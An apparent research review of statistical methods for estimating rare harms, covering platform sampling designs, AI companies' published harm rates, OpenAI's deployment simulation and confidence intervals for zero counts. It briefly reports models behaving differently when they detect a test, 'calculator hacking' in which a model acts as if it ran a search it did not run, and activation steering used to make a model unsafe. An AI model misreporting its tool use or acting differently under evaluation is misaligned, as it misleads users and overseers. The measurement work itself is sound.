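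The method relies too heavily on the pilot. In a test on real online comments, it put 1,506 of 2,000 labels in the fifth of comments where a classifier was least confident, more than twice the ideal 703. Morikawa and colleagues' alternative allows for uncertainty by picking a random plausible variance for each stratum before placing each label. Strata with few labels have a wide range of plausible variances, so they keep getting some labels. The alternative's mean squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal in both tests. The researchers also advise a minimum quota for each stratum. Quotas matter even more for harms with a prevalence far below 2%, since a small pilot would probably find no positives in most strata.

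### Pinterest's daily sample

The system that Dobi and colleagues describe at Pinterest gives each item a weight based on its views v<sub>j</sub> and risk score s<sub>j</sub>:

w<sub>j</sub> = v<sub>j</sub><sup>ν</sup> × (s<sub>j</sub><sup>γ</sup> + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection. Setting both to zero gives a uniform sample of items, while ν = 1 and γ = 0 gives sampling by views alone. Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε ensures that items with very low scores can still be selected, and new items without a score can be assigned the day's median score.

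To draw the sample in one pass through the data, the system generates a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −log(U) ÷ w<sub>j</sub> and keeps the items with the smallest results. After the labelling, it applies the Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator, which Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz's work from 1943 inspired. With q<sub>i</sub> as the item's weight divided by the sum of all weights:

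estimated prevalence = Σ (v<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub> ÷ q<sub>i</sub>) ÷ Σ (v<sub>i</sub> ÷ q<sub>i</sub>)

The ratio's numerator estimates violating views and its denominator estimates all views, both scaled by the same factor, which cancels. Hesterberg found that ratio estimators of this kind are often less precise than the simpler estimator when estimating small probabilities, though using a defensive mixture removed most of the difference in his test.

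Pinterest can use one daily sample for all the breakdowns mentioned earlier because it stores where each sampled item's views came from. If an item got 900 views in search and 100 in the home feed, a single label counts towards both rates.

Pinterest compared this design with sampling by views alone, using the same number of labels. For three unnamed policies, the share of positives in the sample was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high. Precision needn't rise by the same factor, as the worked example shows. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score raised positives from 0.5% to 1.9% of the sample and narrowed the interval by 46%. Sampling by views alone would have needed about 3.4 times as many labels to produce an interval that narrow.

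Pinterest typically uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels per policy each day, enough to detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% between one week and another. But violations of these policies are probably not extremely rare. For the policy with 10,000 labels, the paper's formula implies a daily interval of about ±7%, as narrow as a uniform sample with nearly 900 positives would give. That precision would be very hard to achieve with 10,000 labels if only 0.01% of views violated the policy.

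#### Relying too much on the score

The simulation also tested larger values of γ, with 10,000 labels each time. Raising γ from 1 to 2 narrowed the interval by about a further 15%. At γ = 4, about a fifth of the sampled items were violations, yet the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, and wider than when the researchers ignored the score. The sample contained few low-score items, and these had such large weights that a handful of them dominated each estimate.

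Dobi and colleagues track this problem with a standard approximation of the effective sample size, based on how unequal the weights are. At γ = 4, it fell to about 1% of the number of labels, or around 100 for 10,000 labels. They recommend the smallest γ that yields enough positives.

The best γ depends on how the score relates to the harm rate. If the score were an accurate probability of harm, γ = 0.5 would be best under the square-root rule. In the simulated data, the harm rate rises much faster than the score, so higher values work better. Another platform would need to check its own scores before using Pinterest's setting.

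The researchers then made the score worse at separating violations from harmless content. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals became 27% wider with a moderately worse score and 63% wider with a much worse one. This matches the theory, since the weights correct for the score's effect on which items the platform samples. The approximate effective sample size barely changed because the weights were no more unequal than before. The intervals widened because the sample contained fewer positives, so Pinterest monitors the number of positives as well as the effective sample size.

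### Combining strata with importance sampling

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combine stratified and importance sampling to estimate how often a classifier makes mistakes. They allocate labels to strata in proportion to their size, then use importance sampling within each stratum. They prove that this beats ordinary stratified sampling with the same allocation when importance sampling lowers the average variance within strata, weighted by stratum size, even if it raises the variance in some of them.

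Their other theorem, which compares the combined design with importance sampling alone, doesn't hold in general. The formula is right if both designs put the same share of labels in each stratum, but risk scores are usually used to change those shares. The example with 10,000 labels is a counterexample. If all views within a stratum have the same score, the combined design amounts to giving the high-risk stratum 100 labels, and its relative standard error is 31%. Importance sampling with the square-root rule gets 17%, yet the combined design is better according to the theorem's condition.

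Their experiments are more useful as a guide. On a private Amazon dataset where the classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time, the combined design with 500 labels was 6.3 times as efficient as random sampling, compared with 4.2 times for importance sampling alone and 2.6 for stratification alone. Importance sampling alone did about as well as the combination with 2,500 labels, and better than it on a set of handwritten digits with 80 labels. None of the six datasets had an error rate below 0.44%, so the size of the gains at 0.01% is unclear. For rare harms, the combination probably makes most sense when the strata divide content by something other than risk, such as language, and the score guides sampling within each stratum.

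### Where the designs break

#### Harm that the score cannot see

A new kind of scam or fake image may get a low risk score because the classifier's training data included nothing like it. Suppose such content doubles the low-risk harm rate in the worked example from 0.02% to 0.04%. The overall rate rises by a fifth, but the platform would expect about 3.4 positives in the low-risk sample instead of 1.7, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimate is still unbiased, but detecting the change takes many samples.

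A similar problem affects tests of AI models that use importance sampling to estimate rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that when a design seldom samples the relevant failures, its estimates fall far below the true count, or far above it if one of those failures is sampled.

Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of selection. A moderation queue of only the highest-risk posts is useful for removing content, but the harmful share of the queue isn't an estimate of the harmful share of the platform. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026), a master's thesis, discusses the bias that comes from treating such data as a random sample.

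#### People who adapt to the classifier

People spreading harmful content may learn what the classifier misses and upload more of it. Allocations based on old data then assign too few labels to low-scoring content. Liu suggests giving recent labels more weight and using a defensive mixture. YouTube recalculates its allocation every day from the previous 90 days, and Barnett suggests comparing this with a shorter window, such as 30 days. A shorter window reflects changes sooner but contains fewer positives. In the lowest-risk stratum of his test, 90 days would yield about 94 positives and 30 days about 31.

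Barnett expects daily reallocation to reduce or even prevent any increase in sampling error if the score becomes less predictive. Expecting it to prevent the increase entirely seems too optimistic, because reallocation can correct for a score that has become misleading but can't restore lost information. If the score becomes no better than chance, the best the platform can do is sample by views alone.

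#### Missing verdicts

Reviewers don't always finish labelling a sample before the platform calculates the rate. Suppose that in the worked example they have reviewed all 1,620 high-risk views but only half of the low-risk ones. If the platform applies the importance sampling formula and divides by the number of views reviewed, it gets about 0.155% on average, which is more than 50% too high. If it divides by all 10,000 sampled views, it gets 0.09%, which is too low.

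Liu's solution is post-stratification. The platform calculates the harm rate among the reviewed views in each stratum, then weights it by the stratum's known share of all views. This gives the right answer on average if views with missing verdicts are as likely to be harmful as others with the same score. It doesn't work if harmful items take longer to review, because their verdicts would then be missing more often within each stratum. Reweighting by score can't fix this, so Liu recommends waiting until few verdicts are missing.

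#### Researchers without view logs

Outside researchers usually lack the view logs and risk scores, so they don't know how likely any item was to enter their sample. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), a group of fact-checkers and researchers asked six platforms for random samples of 200,000 posts per language. Only LinkedIn provided one. TikTok and YouTube gave access to their data interfaces, and the group relied on search functions and outside tools for the other three.

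The researchers collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025, mostly by searching for around 100 keywords in each of four languages. They then drew 500 posts per platform and country, in proportion to views. Weighting by views makes the sample reflect what people saw among the collected posts, but it can't account for posts that the searches missed. The resulting rate covers certain topics rather than everything on the platform, and it may depend on the choice of keywords, which the researchers examined in a separate study.

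Samples of 500 were large enough because misleading content was common in the collected posts, making up about 25% of the view-weighted sample on TikTok. If a harm makes up 0.01% of views, only about one in 20 samples of that size would contain any cases.

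## How AI companies estimate the share of harmful outputs

AI companies have logs that outside researchers lack, at least for the models they host. They could sample real replies, have labellers check them and publish a generation rate. Instead, much of what they publish is enforcement counts, such as banned accounts, or failure rates on prompts that testers chose for their difficulty. Neither measures the share of a system's real outputs that is harmful.

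### Enforcement counts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. The count doesn't show how much of the rise came from misuse rather than from more users or more detection. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from unsupported countries, so some of the banned accounts may have produced nothing harmful.

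Appeals rose from 52,000 to 398,000 between the two periods, and successful appeals rose from 1,700 (about 3% of appeals) to 42,000 (about 11%). This suggests that Anthropic caught more people by mistake as it expanded enforcement, although the mix of people who appealed may also have changed.

Counts of child-safety reports are no easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic filed 15,079 in the same period. Neither company gives a denominator, so the eightfold difference could come entirely from OpenAI having more users.

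Many of these reports don't concern AI outputs. About five in six of Anthropic's came from hash matching, which compares files that users upload with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Anthropic's figure for the previous half-year, 5,005, counted pieces of content rather than reports, so the two figures can't be compared to show a trend.

### Failure rates on chosen prompts

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested four chatbots against six kinds of harm listed in a Canadian online safety bill. They ran 420 multi-turn adversarial conversations, and 145 of these (35%) ended with the chatbot producing the harmful content in full.

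The developer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which other companies build into their own apps, each failed in 62% of conversations. The consumer apps failed in 38% for ChatGPT and 67% for Gemini. Meta AI's app failed in 5%, and the developer version of Claude Haiku in 2%. With about 60 conversations per system, chance could easily explain the gap between Gemini's two versions, but not the gap between Gemini and Claude.

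These rates measure how well each system resists a persistent attacker, not how often it produces harmful content in ordinary use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved both on "challenging prompts" and in actual use. The challenging prompts are real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. For the rates in actual use, an AI labeller checked about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 2026.

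| Disallowed content | Failures on challenging prompts | Share of replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Help with violent crime | 2.9% | 0.016% |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 0.011% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% |

The test results rank the categories in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 failed 2.5 times as often on the violence prompts as on the sexual ones, but in real use disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violent content. The model passed every challenging prompt about non-violent crime but helped with such crimes in about one in 8,800 real replies. Real rates depend on how common each kind of request is, as well as how often the model fails.

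The right-hand column shows generation rates for part of ChatGPT's traffic. The rows on crime are the closest to misuse as defined earlier, because sexual or violent content can break OpenAI's rules without anyone intending harm.

### Distress in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the clearest published case of measuring a rare event in chatbot traffic. It concerns users in distress rather than misuse, but the difficulties of measurement are similar. OpenAI estimated how common three kinds of warning sign were:

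| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Unusual emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is higher because it counts anyone who showed the sign during the week, however many ordinary messages that person also sent. The two columns are related as follows:

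share of messages = share of users × (messages with the sign per affected user ÷ messages per average user)

For psychosis or mania, the fraction in brackets is about one seventh. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, affected users would have sent about five that showed signs of it. Because of rounding, the true share of users could be from about 4 to 15 times the true share of messages.

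The definitions for suicide also differ. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, so the columns can't be used to work out how many such messages each affected user sent.

The share of users would probably also be higher over a year than over a single week, because more people would show a sign at least once. The share of messages need not change. A company could therefore describe the same traffic with a small percentage of messages or a much larger percentage of yearly users.

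Neither column measures the share of harmful replies, since ChatGPT may respond well to a person in distress. That share would be the share of messages multiplied by how often ChatGPT responds badly to them. OpenAI estimated that an update cut bad responses to signs of psychosis, mania and other mental health problems by 65% in real traffic, but it didn't publish the rate before or after.

OpenAI published a result for more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, in which the new model fell short 8% of the time. It selected those conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Multiplying 8% by 0.01% to get 0.0008% would therefore be a mistake.

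OpenAI gave no confidence intervals or sample sizes for its estimates and said they might change substantially as its methods improved. It also has to accept some false alarms from its detection system to catch enough real cases.

### Simulating a release

The estimates so far describe models that people were already using. In 2026 OpenAI published a method for forecasting a new model's rates before release, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

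1. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. An AI labeller checks the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share that it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, the same labeller checks the new model's real replies, and OpenAI compares the results with the forecast.

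The simulation uses requests in roughly the proportions in which people make them, unlike a conventional safety test. It is also harder for a model to recognise as a test, and a model may behave better when it detects one. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests.

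#### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, of which 11 covered disallowed or unsafe content and nine covered the model's own misbehaviour, such as lying about its tools.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median forecast error at a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would give a forecast of 15 or about 7. For disallowed content, 13 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts.

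But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did only about as well overall as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It had smaller errors in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, though OpenAI couldn't have known in advance which categories those would be.

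The comparison is more credible because OpenAI registered its forecasts publicly. It revised them after GPT-5.4's release, but before the team looked at the results. The team later found it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The correction made the simulation look worse compared with the simple assumption, and the paper reports the corrected result.

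The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was 21 times too low. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Calculator hacking is misbehaviour by the model rather than misuse, but an error of that size would matter just as much in a forecast of scams.

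For disallowed content, the largest error was in extremism. The simulation predicted that the rate would rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, but it rose to 4.6. In a sample of 200,000 replies, a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 is only two or three cases, so chance alone could have changed the predicted rate considerably.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. A perfectly realistic simulation would have produced the same rates as the real replies, apart from chance. The rates often differed, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. Without errors of this kind, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

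#### What the simulation leaves out

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

The ChatGPT samples also exclude a lot of traffic:

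- the API, through which developers connect their own software to OpenAI's models
- ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding agent Codex
- conversations with file attachments
- temporary chats
- users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

Misuse could well be more common in some of the usage that OpenAI's published rates exclude. Someone running a large scam has reason to automate it through the API, and someone with something to hide may prefer temporary chats. Forging a document or altering a person's photograph often starts with an uploaded file. These rates therefore don't measure how common misuse is across all of OpenAI's products.

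The simulation also stops after one reply. If a new model refuses a harmful request, a real user may rephrase it until the model complies. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns.

Outside researchers can run a rougher version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's private data. WildChat may be less suitable for studying misuse because its users agreed to have their chats published.

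OpenAI has since used deployment simulation for newer models. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and concluded that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those warnings concerned misalignment, so they don't show how often people misuse the models.

### Estimating the chance of a very rare reply

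A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models that their developers had trained to be safe. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each question, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

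These percentages are shares of questions, and the chance that any one reply is harmful can still be tiny. If that chance is p, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 10,000 is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>10,000</sup>, which is 63% when p = 0.01%.

Measuring such small chances directly takes thousands of replies per question. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling. Platforms use risk scores to oversample likely violations. To similar effect, the researchers make an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful replies more often.

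To make the unsafe version, they record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and calculate the average difference. Adding this difference back while the model writes, a technique known as activation steering, makes harmful replies more likely. The researchers then draw k replies x<sub>i</sub> from the unsafe version and calculate:

estimated chance of harm = (1/k) × Σ h(x<sub>i</sub>) × p(x<sub>i</sub>) ÷ q(x<sub>i</sub>)

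Here h is 1 if an AI labeller judges the reply harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model would write exactly that reply, and q is the same probability for the unsafe version. Both probabilities are known, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply.

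Suppose 400 of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. Each harmful reply then counts as a thousandth of a case, so the estimated share of harmful replies from the original is 0.4 ÷ 1,000, or 0.04%.

The method works poorly if the unsafe version is too different from the original, because it may then rarely write the harmful replies that the original would give. The researchers can keep the two close by blending their probabilities for each word, much like a defensive mixture, or by letting the unsafe version write only the opening of a reply and having the original finish it. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point by testing combinations on a tenth of the questions.

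With 1,000 replies per question, the method's estimates generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than brute force, and 500 were enough to estimate a chance of around one in 10,000. The researchers can't check much smaller estimates this way, since 10,000 ordinary replies would usually contain no harmful ones.

Small changes in wording sometimes greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model handles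 the underlying request safely.

#### Alternatives to an unsafe model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. The original model starts many replies to a prompt at once, and the method pauses them at regular intervals. At each pause, it copies unfinished replies that seem to be heading towards harm and drops some of the others, adjusting the replies' weights so that each group of similar replies keeps its total probability. The combined weight of the harmful replies at the end is an unbiased estimate of the chance of harm for that prompt.

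In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 replies per prompt, this method had errors of 14% to 26% for three kinds of harmful request, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But the outputs being measured were not especially rare, with true chances between 0.25% and 3.8%. For a small story-writing model with a true chance of about one in 80,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

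The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues first estimated the share of stories that were toxic under one definition, then widened the definition and reused the same samples. Under the widest definition, the unsafe-model method's estimate was 58% too low, because that method had concentrated on stories that were toxic under the old definition. The best versions of the weighted ensemble were off by 1% to 2%.

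Both methods need access to the model's internals, but even then, extremely rare outputs are hard to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on very small models, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero, while others tended to overestimate. Which error is worse depends on the use. A company checking for catastrophic failures may prefer an estimate that is too high, but too many false alarms would waste its auditors' time.

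### From one prompt to real traffic

The chance of harm given a prompt becomes part of a generation rate only when weighted by how often people send that prompt:

generation rate = Σ (share of prompts that are *c* × chance of a harmful reply to *c*)

If one message in 10,000 asks a certain harmful question and the model gives a harmful answer 0.01% of the time, the question adds only one harmful reply per 100 million messages to the generation rate. But a person who asks it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A low generation rate therefore does little to rule out harms that require only one success, such as obtaining dangerous instructions.

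The mix of prompts can change the result as much as the choice of model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often models wrote extremely long replies to artificial prompts. One Nvidia model did so for 54.5% of the prompts from one source and 0.93% of those from another. The researchers therefore warn against treating their figures as rates in real use.

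Another option is to predict the riskiest prompt that users will send. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose chance of a harmful reply is at most τ, then:

chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)<sup>n</sup>

If one prompt in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, a model that receives 50,000 prompts has a 99% chance of receiving at least one that does. In a test, Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 reworded questions to predict the highest risks in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the random split could put rewordings of the same question in both groups, so the test was easier than predicting what new users will ask.

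*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates further, using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. The method fits a curve to the riskiest prompts in a test set and extends it to the much larger number of prompts that a released model will receive. This requires far fewer prompts than direct observation, but the forecasts have no uncertainty estimates. They also assume that future prompts will resemble past ones, which may not hold because people who plan misuse have reason to try something new.

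These calculations give the harmful share of real traffic only if the prompts are a representative sample. Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling to extend deployment simulation to rates too low for it to measure now, but leave this to future work. Stratified sampling would still miss harmful requests that people start making only after a new model has new abilities, because older conversations would not contain them.

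### Why companies measure outputs, and what this misses

The main argument for the generation rate is that an AI company can act on it directly. The company can retrain the model, filter its replies or ban users, and then check whether the rate falls. Exposure prevalence also depends on how platforms rank and remove posts, which the AI company usually doesn't control.

The company can also estimate the rate before releasing a model, whereas platforms can measure views only after people have seen the content. If a simulation had shown OpenAI a sharp rise in help with violent crime, it could have delayed the release before any user received such a reply. The company also knows where the content came from, since its own system produced it.

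A company can lower the share of its outputs that are harmful without reducing harm. If it adds its chatbot to a search engine and the number of harmless replies doubles, the share roughly halves while the number of harmful replies stays the same. It could also lower the share by refusing many legitimate requests along with the harmful ones. Publishing the number of harmful replies and the share of harmless requests refused would help readers notice both problems.

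Each harmful reply also counts equally toward the rate, whatever happens to it afterwards. ChatGPT wrote seven tweets in one reply to the user linked to Rybar, and that reply would have counted once even if nobody had posted them.

Open-weight models that people run privately are a larger gap. Before release, the developer can estimate the chance of a harmful reply to a given prompt, but it can't later observe which prompts people send. Users can also change the model. Anyone who has downloaded it can apply the steering that Angell and colleagues use to make a model unsafe, so estimates for the original version may not reflect the versions in use well. If stricter safeguards in ChatGPT lead scammers to switch to a private model, OpenAI's generation rate will fall even if the scammers send as many messages as before.

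## Confidence intervals when almost nothing is found

Suppose a platform samples 100,000 views at random and its labellers find no violations. The estimated rate is 0%, but a sample can easily miss a rare harm.

### What a zero count can rule out

If the true rate is p, the chance that n random views contain no violations is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean sample. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the rate that would give a clean sample only a 5% chance:

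(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a random sample of n views contains no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For a sample of 100,000 views, the bound is 0.003%. If the platform served a billion views in the period, as many as 30,000 of them could have been violating.

The rule is common in medicine, where a trial may find no cases of a suspected side effect. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe after a series of operations without complications. Some AI researchers now also report an upper limit when they find no cases. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an AI evaluation method, found no false signals among 20 components, and reported an upper limit of 13.9% instead of a rate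 of zero.

The bound depends on the confidence level. A two-sided 95% interval normally allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When the count is zero, the lower limit is also zero and can't be above the true rate, so the interval has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. Its upper limit is about 3.7 ÷ n, or 0.0037% for the same 100,000 clean views. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records match a description, uses 90% confidence, which gives a limit of about 2.3 ÷ n, or 0.0023%.

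The rule also shows how large a clean sample must be. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 views, and ruling out 0.0001% takes 3 million. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to safety tests with 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set. Passing all 520 is strong evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to pass them all as one that fails 1% of the time, but for failure rates of 0.05% and 0.1% the ratio is only 1.3.

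Using an upper bound as an estimate can cause large errors. Suppose the 100,000 clean views came equally from ten countries of the same size. Each country's bound is 0.03%, so averaging the ten bounds gives 0.03% for the whole platform, which is ten times the bound from the pooled sample. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious bounds can cause this kind of error when people use them in further calculations.

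Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian analysis, which combines the sample with a prior that states which rates were plausible beforehand. When the count is zero, the result depends heavily on the prior. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, the 95% upper bound is again about 3 ÷ n. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when nothing is known beforehand, it is about 1.9 ÷ n. They therefore prefer to use real prior information. If an earlier sample of the same size contained two violations and the rate has probably not changed, combining the two samples gives a reasonable estimate of 2 in 200,000, or 0.001%. For a new kind of harm, though, there may be no earlier sample.

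### Why the usual interval fails

When a sample contains a few violations, the most common choice is the Wald interval. If p̂ is the violating share of the sample, the interval is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

For 5 violations in 10,000 views, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.006% to 0.094%. For no violations it gives 0% to 0%, and for one, two or three the lower limit is below zero.

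The formula calculates the standard error, which is the square root term, from the estimate, so a sample that happens to contain too few violations also gives too narrow an interval. The interval extends equally far in both directions, although small counts are skewed. If a platform expects five violations, it may find twelve but can't find fewer than zero.

Statisticians test an interval method by calculating its coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the coverage of the Wald interval can change abruptly. When the true rate is 0.5%, a 95% Wald interval has 94.5% coverage with a sample of 591 and 79.2% with a sample of 592.

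The whole drop comes from the samples with exactly one violation, which make up about 15% of all samples. Their intervals extend to just under 2.96 violations, whatever the sample size. In a sample of 592, the expected number is 2.96, so these intervals now narrowly miss it.

Brown and colleagues show that an expected count of five or ten, the minimum in many textbooks, is too low for the Wald interval. Even in very large samples, the interval's coverage can be about 87% when the expected count is five and 93% when it is ten.

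### Wilson, exact and other intervals

The Wilson interval changes how the standard error is calculated. It contains every rate p that satisfies:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error now depends on the rate under test instead of the estimate, so higher rates get a larger allowance for chance. For 5 violations in 10,000, the interval runs from 0.021% to 0.117%, which extends more than twice as far above the estimate of 0.05% as below it.

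The exact method, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of finding five or fewer violations, and its lower limit is the rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of finding five or more. The resulting interval is 0.016% to 0.117%.

Two other methods are common. The Agresti–Coull interval adds two violations and two harmless views to the sample, then applies the Wald formula. The Jeffreys interval is the middle 95% of the Bayesian posterior distribution under the Jeffreys prior. The table compares all five methods for samples of 10,000 views. The last column gives their coverage when the true rate is 0.05%, which means an expected count of five violations.

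| Method | No violations found | Five violations found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 0.006% to 0.094% | 87% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.038% | 0.021% to 0.117% | 96% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0% to 0.048% | 0.018% to 0.122% | 96% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 0.025% | 0.019% to 0.110% | 93% |
| Exact | 0% to 0.037% | 0.016% to 0.117% | 98% |

The exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true rate, but its intervals are usually wider than they need to be. Wilson intervals come closer to 95% coverage on average, but their coverage can fall well below that at particular rates, including one that matters for rare harms. When the expected number of violations in a sample is just under 0.18, about one sample in six contains a violation. Nearly all of those samples give a Wilson interval that lies entirely above the true rate, so coverage is only 84%.

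Researchers disagree about which interval to recommend. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small AI tests and consider exact intervals too wide. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals had 92.5% coverage, but this figure is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so it is weak evidence about coverage at rates near 0.01%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends Agresti–Coull intervals but describes the extra width of exact intervals as a modest drawback.

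The exact method seems the better choice for a public claim that a harm is below some level, because its guarantee holds whatever the true rate is. Wilson is a sensible default for routine monitoring, where intervals that are always too wide would hide real changes. The choice matters less as the number of violations in the sample grows, and all five methods give similar intervals at about 100.

### Intervals for weighted samples

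These formulas assume that every view had the same chance of selection. Oversampling risky content usually makes an estimate more precise but makes that precision harder to judge.

The rule of three applies directly only when views are sampled uniformly. If 4,000 uniformly sampled views contain no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 3 ÷ 4,000, or 0.075%. In Barnett's test of YouTube's method, the lowest-risk stratum contained 80% of views but received only 2,098 of the 4,000 labels. If no stratum's sample contained a violation, all the remaining violations could still be in the lowest-risk stratum, and the bound would be 0.8 × 3 ÷ 2,098, or 0.11%. A tighter bound would require trusting the risk scores. If a defensive mixture makes a fraction λ of its n draws in proportion to views alone and finds no violations, the bound is at most 3 ÷ (λn).

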